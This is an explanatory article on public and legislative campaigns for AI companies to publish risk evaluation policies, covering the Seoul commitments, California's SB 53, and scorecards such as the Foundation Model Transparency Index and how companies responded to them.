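# Public campaigns for the publication of AI companies' risk evaluation policies

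## What campaigners ask AI companies to publish

Since 2023, civil-society groups, academics and some lawmakers have pressed the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish risk evaluation policies. In such a policy, a company states which severe risks it tests its models for, what test result it would regard as too dangerous, and what it will do if a model produces that result. Companies give these policies different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

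Campaigners ask each company to state publicly, in advance, the point at which it would stop or slow down development. The demand appears modest because it does not require a company to stop building anything today. Campaigners hope that a company will find it harder to justify crossing a limit it published before money depended on the decision. Judging whether this works requires distinguishing three easily confused claims: that a company published a document, that a campaign caused it to do so, and that the document binds the company to anything.

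### How such a policy works

Larch, a hypothetical company, has nearly finished a new model and worries that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A year ago, Larch promised in its risk evaluation policy to test for this risk with a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures the worst a model can do rather than what it does for ordinary users. Larch recruits people with basic training in biology, gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and asks everyone to plan a harmless laboratory procedure about as hard as the dangerous one. The test uses a version of the model that does not refuse requests, because a determined attacker might get around refusals. In the search-engine group, 15% produce a workable plan, compared with 55% in the model group.

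The model has passed the test, which is the bad outcome. Larch's policy contains a threshold, a level of capability or risk that triggers a consequence. Suppose Larch set it at double the success rate of the search-engine group. Above the threshold, the company must have safeguards in place: filters that block weapons questions, monitoring of accounts, and security strong enough to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief with the weights could run the model without the filters. If the safeguards are ready, Larch may release the model. If they are not, its pause commitment requires it to hold back the release, or stop training more capable models, until they are.

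Real policies have a similar structure but involve less arithmetic. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also uses biological weapons as an example. The proposal came from METR, then called ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Under it, a developer that could not prevent misuse would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally, and one that could not protect the weights would have to avoid developing further models with such capabilities until its security improved.

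OpenAI sets its threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. It gives no percentage, so OpenAI has to judge what counts as meaningful. Anthropic ran into the same difficulty. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests are not enough to show that the risk is high, and a long trial in a working laboratory also gave ambiguous results. The threshold did not settle whether the safeguards were needed, so Anthropic used its own judgement and applied them as a precaution.

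Larch's risk evaluation policy covers every model it will build, whereas its safety report, which companies usually call a model card or system card, would cover only this one. The report would give the 15% and the 55%, the safeguards in place and the decision to release. Readers need the policy to tell whether the reported results should have led Larch to stop, and they need the report to check whether Larch did what the policy promised.

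### From one policy to twelve

METR published its proposal on 26 September 2023. It wanted a developer to state the capabilities it could not safely handle, the protections it needed, the tests that would give early warning, its readiness to pause, and how outsiders could verify all this. METR argued that the idea should appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, because such a policy halts development only if the tests find signs of danger. It expected third parties to compare and criticize companies' policies, which is more or less what the scorecards later did. It did not think voluntary promises would be enough. A month later, after some readers feared that the proposal would be taken as a substitute for regulation, METR edited the text to rule that out.

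Anthropic had published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). METR had been consulting several parties before it posted, so the dates are weak evidence of who had the idea. A public campaign plays no part in either organisation's account. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top" in which rivals would adopt similar policies, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. The timing is consistent with this account, but Anthropic is describing its own influence.

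By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies and lists nine recurring elements.

| Element | What the company sets out | Policies with it (of 12) | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
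| Security of model weights | Protection against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse by users | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it would not release a model | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | When it would stop building a model | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation | Testing that tries to draw out everything a model can do | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
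| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 | none |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 | none |

The universal elements are the easiest to promise. Full elicitation is the least common, but tests are unreliable without it. A company that does not try hard to bring out a dangerous ability may not find it, and the test will then not show that the model has crossed a threshold.

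These counts also don't measure how strong each commitment is. A company that says exactly when it would stop is counted the same as one that only mentions being able to. OpenAI is among the nine with conditions for halting deployment, but in the passages that METR quotes, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. xAI sets numerical thresholds. It would deploy a model that answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Nvidia is counted under halting development because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

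The policies also cover different risks. Most deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, while Cohere's focuses more on malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

Pause commitments have proved the least durable part. METR's count used an older version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced on 24 February 2026 with one that drops the commitment, so the figures of nine and eight are probably each one too high now. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Anthropic reasoned that less careful developers would take the lead if it paused while others did not, and that a threshold that triggers a pause gives a company a reason not to admit reaching it.

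The old promise was also weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it, partly because Anthropic now promises regular reports on its overall level of risk, and partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

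### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

Campaigners can point to one promise that many companies made in the same words, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, three days before the follow-up summit opened in Paris.

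That summit was the deadline. By then each company was to have published "a safety framework focused on severe risks". The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI laws and policies, is fairly specific about the contents. A signatory undertakes to:

- assess the risks of its models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training;
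- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples;
- explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds;
- set out what it will do if a model reaches one and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all.

Companies must be open about how they carry out the commitments unless openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In that case they should share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. This exception appears in the paragraph on transparency about implementation and isn't attached to the separate duty to publish a framework by the Paris summit. So a company could reasonably withhold some test details on commercial grounds, but it is hard to see how it could withhold the whole policy. No one is assigned to decide what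 is disproportionate, so that decision is presumably left to the company.

The commitments are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for breaking them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that regulation would have to accompany them. When a reporter asked the British technology ministry whether it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). In July 2025, a member of parliament asked what the government was doing to make signatories keep their commitments. The minister replied that the government expected them to do so and that its AI Security Institute was talking to the major developers, according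 to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Not all signatories have done so, and METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed no framework for six of the twenty.

### The instruments and how they are meant to work

With no regulator to enforce the promise, outsiders have had to make silence or vagueness costly in other ways.

A petition asks one company for one thing and collects signatures in support. It puts pressure on the company through customers and potential recruits, so it should work best on a firm that sells to, or hires from, the kind of people who sign. An open letter needs fewer but more influential signatories, such as scientists or members of parliament. It relies on press coverage and, when lawmakers sign, on the company's awareness that they could legislate next.

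A scorecard grades several companies on the same list of items, or indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria. When a company's grade is lower than a rival's, employees can raise it with management, and investors can use it as a rough measure of risk without doing their own analysis. A comparative review is a similar exercise in academic form. It compares policies with an outside standard and gives reasons at length, mostly for regulators and the companies' own policy staff. A tracker lists what each company promised, by when, and whether it has delivered. METR's list is close to a tracker. It gives no grades, and METR states that including a policy does not mean endorsing it.

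Much of the theory about customers, staff and investors is conjecture about what companies care about. The argument about reputation in general is more developed. Williams and Freund reason that Anthropic's pause commitment gave the company more to lose by deploying an unsafe model, because breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. But Anthropic could also rewrite the promise, which it did.

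Rivalry has a better record, but it can also weaken commitments. Anthropic hoped competition would raise other companies' standards, but later gave competition as its reason for dropping its commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

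The campaigns are best documented where they have gone through lawmakers. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the state's bill on publishing risk evaluation policies lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. To support making publication compulsory, legislators noted in the bill's findings that the major developers already published such policies voluntarily, as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

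### Laws that require publication

That bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a risk evaluation policy, justify any material change within 30 days, and publish a safety report with each new model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with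 a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and companies can meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. SB 53 has no such condition, but it requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks before deployment and to follow that process. The Code requires companies to publish less than SB 53 does, because signatories must release only a summary of their policy, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. A company's legally binding policy may not be its best-known one. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its statutory obligations,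 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one.

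## Scholars grade companies against government lists of good practice, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, two years before California made publication compulsory, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit that Britain was to host at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their responses on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of 42 recommended practices under nine headings.

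The first heading, "responsible capability scaling", divides the contents of a risk evaluation policy into seven practices. The government wanted thresholds concrete enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. The other eight headings range from the security of model weights to the labelling of AI-generated material.

### How fifteen researchers marked the answers

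Within weeks, fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, had compared the answers with the list. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published their results in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. The group included academics from Oxford and Cambridge, forecasters, experts on AI regulation and people who work on language model security.

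A company got 2 points for each practice that its published policy met, 1 if the policy may have met it and 0 if it did not. The reviewers scored independently, and at least two people checked each score. They converted each company's total, out of a maximum of 84 points, into a percentage and then a letter grade: A from 90%, B from 80%, C from 70%, D from 60%, E from 50% and F below that.

| Company | Score | Points (of 84) | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
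|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Reporting and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security of model weights; preventing misuse |

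Google DeepMind scored 63 of 84 points, or 75%. It could have reached that total by clearly meeting 31 practices, maybe meeting one and failing ten, or by clearly meeting 21 and maybe meeting the other 21. The total doesn't distinguish between these rather different records, but the reviewers put their spreadsheet online so that readers could look at the individual marks and try out their own. OpenAI was one point behind, so changing a single "maybe" to a "meets" would have produced a three-way tie. The 29-point gap between Anthropic and Meta is much harder to attribute to a scorer's judgement.

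The main gap was under the first heading, where only Anthropic had published a policy. Google DeepMind said it was preparing one. OpenAI had announced a team to write its policy, but had not made clear whether the policy would contain thresholds or preparations to pause. Microsoft pointed to OpenAI's unfinished document. The seven practices under this heading were worth 14 points, so they account for at most two thirds of the 21 points that Google DeepMind lost.

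None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data, or the practice of preparing for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. All six met the practice of doing research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers suspected the government had worded too loosely.

The reviewers treated the list as a stricter standard than the government did. They called the 42 items "best practice", but the government had said that best practices did not yet exist for the most advanced AI. It offered the list as a menu, recommended no particular combination, and warned that some items might prove infeasible or undesirable.

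The companies had also prepared their answers before the list was public. According to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), the company first sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October, organised under the nine headings. This may explain why it did badly on data, where the reviewers thought it had taken the heading to mean users' data rather than training data. The government had consulted companies while drafting, so some may have known roughly what the list would contain. Still, a zero could mean that a company did not follow a practice or only that it had not thought to mention it.

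Meta scored low because it releases the weights of its models for anyone to download, which means it cannot keep those weights secure or monitor everyone who uses them. Meta had publicly defended this approach, and a low grade was unlikely to persuade the company to change it.

### When the missing policies appeared

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The reviewers had called for companies to publish such policies, but the dates are little evidence that the companies did so because of the reviews.

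OpenAI was already writing its framework before the reviewers had any answers to grade. It described the work in an update for the summit, dated 26 October 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023) summarises that update. Google DeepMind had also said that a policy was coming, and published it a few days before the Seoul commitments. Meta had the worst grade and took the longest to publish, about fifteen months. The Seoul deadline looks like a better explanation for Meta's timing than a grade from 2023, because Meta published in the month of the deadline.

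The British government's request is also a more likely explanation than the review. It came first, it was from a minister, and companies had to answer before a meeting of world leaders. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants pushed all developers of frontier AI to consider developing and publishing more such policies. OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) presented the company's framework as progress on its promises at Bletchley and Seoul. Those promises can't fully explain the framework either, because it came out five months before the Seoul summit.

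The reviewers may have led a company to move faster or make a draft stricter, but showing that would require evidence from inside a company, such as a draft that changed after the grades came out. The request clearly caused the publication of the October answers, but most of them described policies that did not yet exist, and none bound a company to anything.

*On the UK Summit*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, offers a more modest defence of the exercise. It argues that once the answers were public, outsiders could see which companies were behaving more responsibly and push for improvements or government action.

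### The campaign against scaling policies

Some people who feared advanced AI did not want governments to encourage these policies at all. ControlAI, a campaign group founded in October 2023, thought that responsible scaling policies mainly gave companies permission to scale up. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argued this in *Taking control* (2023), a paper written for the summit, and quoted the physicist Max Tegmark comparing the phrase "responsible scaling" to "clean coal".

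Miotti's main objection was that a typical policy lets a company carry on unless something shows that its model is dangerous. Larch, the hypothetical company with the biology test, could therefore continue after an ambiguous result. Miotti wanted companies to have to show that a model is safe before going further, as companies in other high-risk industries must.

Miotti thought the tests were poor, which would make the choice of rule matter more. Nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or a reliable test for each, and people keep finding new abilities in models that millions already use. Even a test that found a danger might not help, because no company knew how to make a very advanced model safe. Anthropic admitted that it did not yet know what safeguards its higher-risk models would need.

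Miotti also objected that nobody enforced the policies, that a company could abandon its limits if it judged a competitor reckless, and that it did not have to specify what it would do if it found a model was dangerous.

That last complaint was the weakest, since METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy at the time both included a commitment to pause. The objection about competitors has proved much stronger, given Anthropic's reason for later dropping that commitment.

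In place of company policies, Miotti wanted governments to ban anyone outside a single international laboratory from training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, roughly the size of ChatGPT at the time. Companies training somewhat smaller models would first have to prove them safe. Miotti's cap was one hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 begins to apply.

ControlAI also tried to show that it had public backing. In a poll it ran with the polling firm YouGov, 60% of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another group that wanted a pause. This suggests support for ControlAI's broader aim, but doesn't show what respondents thought of scaling policies, which few of them had probably heard of.

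### What ControlAI achieved at the summit

ControlAI dates the campaign to November and December 2023, though it was already active in London in October. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group takes credit for making AI front-page news in Britain and for reversing the endorsement of scaling policies. It also says that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, refused to use the term when asked and gave a speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk, and that the summit's communiqué endorsed neither scaling nor scaling policies.

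The claim about the communiqué is accurate, as scaling policies do not appear in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). But the countries that signed it encouraged developers to be transparent about "their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities", which is a fair description of a risk evaluation policy. ControlAI offers no earlier draft that endorsed scaling policies, so there is no way to tell whether its campaign removed anything.

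"Reversed" overstates what happened in the rest of the summit. Donelan chaired a session on how developers should "scale capability responsibly". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries from the session chairs, records that companies were making significant progress on such policies and needed to put them in place within months. The same summary states that company policies are "just the baseline" and do not replace regulation, which ControlAI could welcome. Participants also suggested that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise. This was close to Miotti's proposal, and the summit left it for later meetings.

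ControlAI gives no date or source for Sunak's refusal to use the term. The term is absent from his speech closing the summit, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), but that is weak evidence for the claim. The speech about extinction is presumably Sunak's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given on 26 October, before the campaign's stated start. In it, Sunak quoted the statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, then added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought extinction would never happen.

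### The case for accepting the policies as a first step

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known reply to critics like Miotti, though he shared many of their fears. He had spent months helping to get such policies adopted. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause AI development immediately. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

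Like METR, Karnofsky hoped that a pause conditional on alarming test results would win over people who think the dangers are remote. Once many people accept that some findings would justify a pause, they can argue about which findings, and good regulation becomes easier to pass. He also thought that rules for AI would be very hard to design well, so it would help if companies made a first attempt and others learned from its faults.

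He took seriously the worry that governments might settle for the companies' policies. He expected lawmakers to treat those policies as a minimum if strict rules had political support. Without that support, he thought an industry standard that included conditional pauses would still be better than nothing. He considered regulation necessary and thought it should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies imposed on themselves.

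Much of the disagreement depends on whether anything stronger was politically possible in 2023. Geoffrey Miller, commenting under the essay, cited surveys suggesting that the public would support an enforced global pause. If so, Karnofsky was compromising too early. Ryan Greenblatt replied that people might back a pause on larger models but would probably balk at one that also covered chips, because it would wreck a powerful industry and eliminate many jobs.

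The laws passed since then support Karnofsky on one point, since California's legislators built on the voluntary policies. But they did not go much beyond them, and SB 53 does not require a policy to include a pause. Karnofsky had named the risk that governments would "simply enshrine" the companies' policies instead of doing something more ambitious, but had judged it fairly low. ControlAI's pessimism looks better founded on this point.

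### Scoring the promises made to the White House

Voluntary promises can be a step towards regulation only if someone checks whether companies keep them. In July 2023, two months before METR's proposal, seven companies made eight promises to the White House about safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined all sixteen companies in a peer-reviewed conference paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

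They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: storing the weights securely, having a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limiting access to staff who need it. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed much of it to vague promises. It is hard to say, for instance, what would count as failing to "advance privacy".

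The average score was 53.3%, or 16 of 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7%, Microsoft with 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta with 66.7% each. Apple came last with 13.3% (four indicators), though it had had the least time. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten.

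Companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which the paper gives an average of 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure counts Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, as the text does, while the higher one gives it full marks, as the table of scores does. Weight security ranks last either way, and the overall average would fall by less than a point if Palantir's full marks were a mistake. The next weakest topic was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%, with eight companies scoring zero. This is odd, because outsiders need to know about a reward for it to encourage them to report flaws.

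All sixteen companies published what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations. Companies have more commercial reason to advertise abilities than dangers. The White House had not asked for thresholds or a commitment to pause, so none of the 30 indicators covered them, and a company could have scored 100% without having a risk evaluation policy.

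The scores measure disclosure better than conduct. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight promises required companies to report publicly. A company might guard its model weights well and, for good reason, say little about how. Some points were also too easy to get. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies got those points without making any models that produce either.

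Several companies had published accounts of how they kept the promises, and Wang and colleagues did not always accept them. Meta counted its public documentation as sharing information with governments and other companies, while the researchers wanted information beyond what Meta had already made public. Salesforce cited its scheme for rewarding people who find software flaws, but did not specify that it covered its AI systems.

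Meta's rise from 48% in the British review to 66.7% here may not reflect improvement, because the two groups used different lists, and the American one gave no half marks and drew on a much wider range of documents. No one scored the sixteen companies before they made their promises, so it is unclear how much of the 53% they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after any such promise, explaining what they have done about each part and what they changed as a result.

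## Stanford's transparency index and what companies disclosed in response

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton graded leading AI developers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that companies build many products on. Six companies appear in all three editions, so their scores can be compared over time, whereas the White House signatories had no earlier score. Rishi Bommasani, who led the project, hoped the scores would motivate companies to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

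Most of the index has little to do with severe risks. It is more useful as evidence of whether companies disclose more when someone grades them, and whether any increase lasts.

### What earns a point

The first edition of the index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 32 covered what goes into building a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 33 covered the model itself; and 35 covered its distribution and use. Two researchers scored every item separately and then settled their disagreements. Companies could contest their scores before publication, and eight of the ten did.

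Twelve indicators dealt directly with risks and safeguards. A company could earn points for describing its model's risks, testing for unintended harms such as bias, testing for deliberate misuse such as disinformation, letting outsiders reproduce those tests, and showing that its safeguards worked. None of the index's 100 indicators covered thresholds or a pause commitment. The closest was an indicator on how the company decided whether to release a model.

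The index awards points for disclosing information, regardless of what the information shows. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that pays the people who label its data one cent an hour. It would get the point for wages if it published that figure, while a company that paid $20 an hour but didn't publish it would not.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added an indicator for thresholds, the levels at which a company would consider a risk unacceptable, run extra checks or allow normal use. Seven of the 13 companies received the point. xAI did not, although METR found numerical thresholds in xAI's policy the same month the index was published. The index team had gathered most of its information in May and June, so it may have used older documents.

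IBM got the point for thresholds even though it was not among the twelve companies on METR's list of safety policies. It also got the point for publishing a risk evaluation when it released its model. In that evaluation, IBM listed scores on seven kinds of harm, including 0.87 for deception and 0.86 for violence, where higher is better. None of the seven was specifically about biological weapons or cyberattacks, which most risk evaluation policies cover. So a company can do well on these indicators without having the kind of risk evaluation policy campaigners mean.

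The overall score is also a poor guide to how open a company is about risk. In 2025, Google scored higher than OpenAI overall (41 to 35), but it earned three of the ten points for risks and safeguards, while OpenAI earned seven. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk evaluations at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, whereas publishing its risks could expose the company to lawsuits.

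### Companies fill in their own reports

| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the information | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | BigCode/Hugging Face/ServiceNow, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

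For the first edition of the index, the researchers searched the web for what companies had already published. For the second, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked 19 companies to submit a report covering every one, and 14 agreed (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). The team had already published sample entries, drawn from nine companies' practices, in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024).

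Companies could include information in these reports that they had never made public. After the researchers sent them draft scores, companies replied by email and video call over several weeks, and could disclose more to earn points they had missed. The final reports were published, so anything a company disclosed to earn a point became public. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a survey for its own scorecard.

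Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised their scores by an average of 14.2 points. That is about two thirds of the 21-point rise in the average score. The rest presumably came from a different set of companies, newer models, and existing documents that the researchers had missed or not credited the first time.

For three companies, the researchers scored the same model against the same indicators in both editions, so the scores are easier to compare. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, rose from 25 to 75 for Jurassic-2 and published the model's first safety report during the process. Meta rose from 54 to 60 for Llama 2. OpenAI rose from 48 to 49 for GPT-4, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate.

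The same request led one company to gain 50 points and another to gain one. New information accounted for roughly half the points that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer each scored, and none of the three was a leading developer of the most powerful models. The training computing power that AI21 Labs and Writer disclosed was in each case less than a hundredth of the level at which SB 53 begins to apply. The companies that responded most to the index were not the ones that most worried campaigners for risk evaluation policies.

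Much of the new information also had little to do with danger. The largest share concerned data labour, which several companies said they did not use. Companies made some progress on risk. None had published tests for several kinds of deliberate misuse in 2023, but four of the 14 got the point for testing for such harms in 2024. Anthropic gained four of the seven risk points between the two editions, but the index had switched from assessing Claude 2 to Claude 3, and the company may have documented the newer model better anyway.

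### How much of the fall in 2025 is real

Stanford announced the third edition under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average score had dropped from 58 to 41, but the researchers had changed which companies they assessed, which indicators they used and, for some companies, how they collected information.

Most of the drop came from a change in which companies were scored. The five companies from the 2024 edition that were missing in 2025 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only six points, from 55.3 to 49.2.

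| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Wrote its own 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | No |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Yes |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Yes |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Yes |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | No |

Participation also fell, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Of the companies approached, 74% submitted a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that did not submit one, and used an AI agent to search for documents they had missed.

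On average, companies that wrote their own reports scored about 54 and the others scored 25. Part of that gap exists because only a company can disclose information it has never published. But the companies that wrote reports were probably also more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can meet only by releasing something publicly, such as its model's weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points on these, compared with 3.5 for the rest.

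Among the seven companies that wrote reports in both years, the average score fell by only two points, from 56 to 54. This small fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had changed most of the 100 indicators. They kept nine, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, and they deliberately made some stricter. In 2024, a company could get a point for vaguely describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

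The average is therefore weak evidence about whether the industry as a whole became more secretive. The changes at individual companies are more informative. Meta lost 29 points while IBM gained 31, although they had been only four points apart in 2024. Harder indicators cannot explain this divergence, since both companies were scored on the same list. Mistral's 37-point fall is less clear-cut because it had chosen an open model for the 2024 edition, while the 2025 score was for a closed one, for which Mistral did not write a report.

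Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published, a change that does not depend on how the researchers score the index. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, but published no such list, and no technical report, for Llama 4.

Wan and colleagues attribute these gaps in disclosure partly to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to hide their training data, and competition a reason to hide how much computing power they use. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers. But IBM earned every point for data and computing, so Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own priorities matter more than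 industry-wide pressures.

IBM may have had less to protect, though. It put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. GPT-4 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars two years earlier. It's not clear that a company spending that much would lose as little by making the same disclosures.

### Did the grades change what companies disclosed?

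Of the 14 companies in the 2024 edition, eight had received a public grade the previous October. The other six had not, which makes them something close to a control group. The six newcomers averaged 57.5, and the eight returning companies averaged one point more. The gap should have been much larger if the grades had pushed companies to disclose more.

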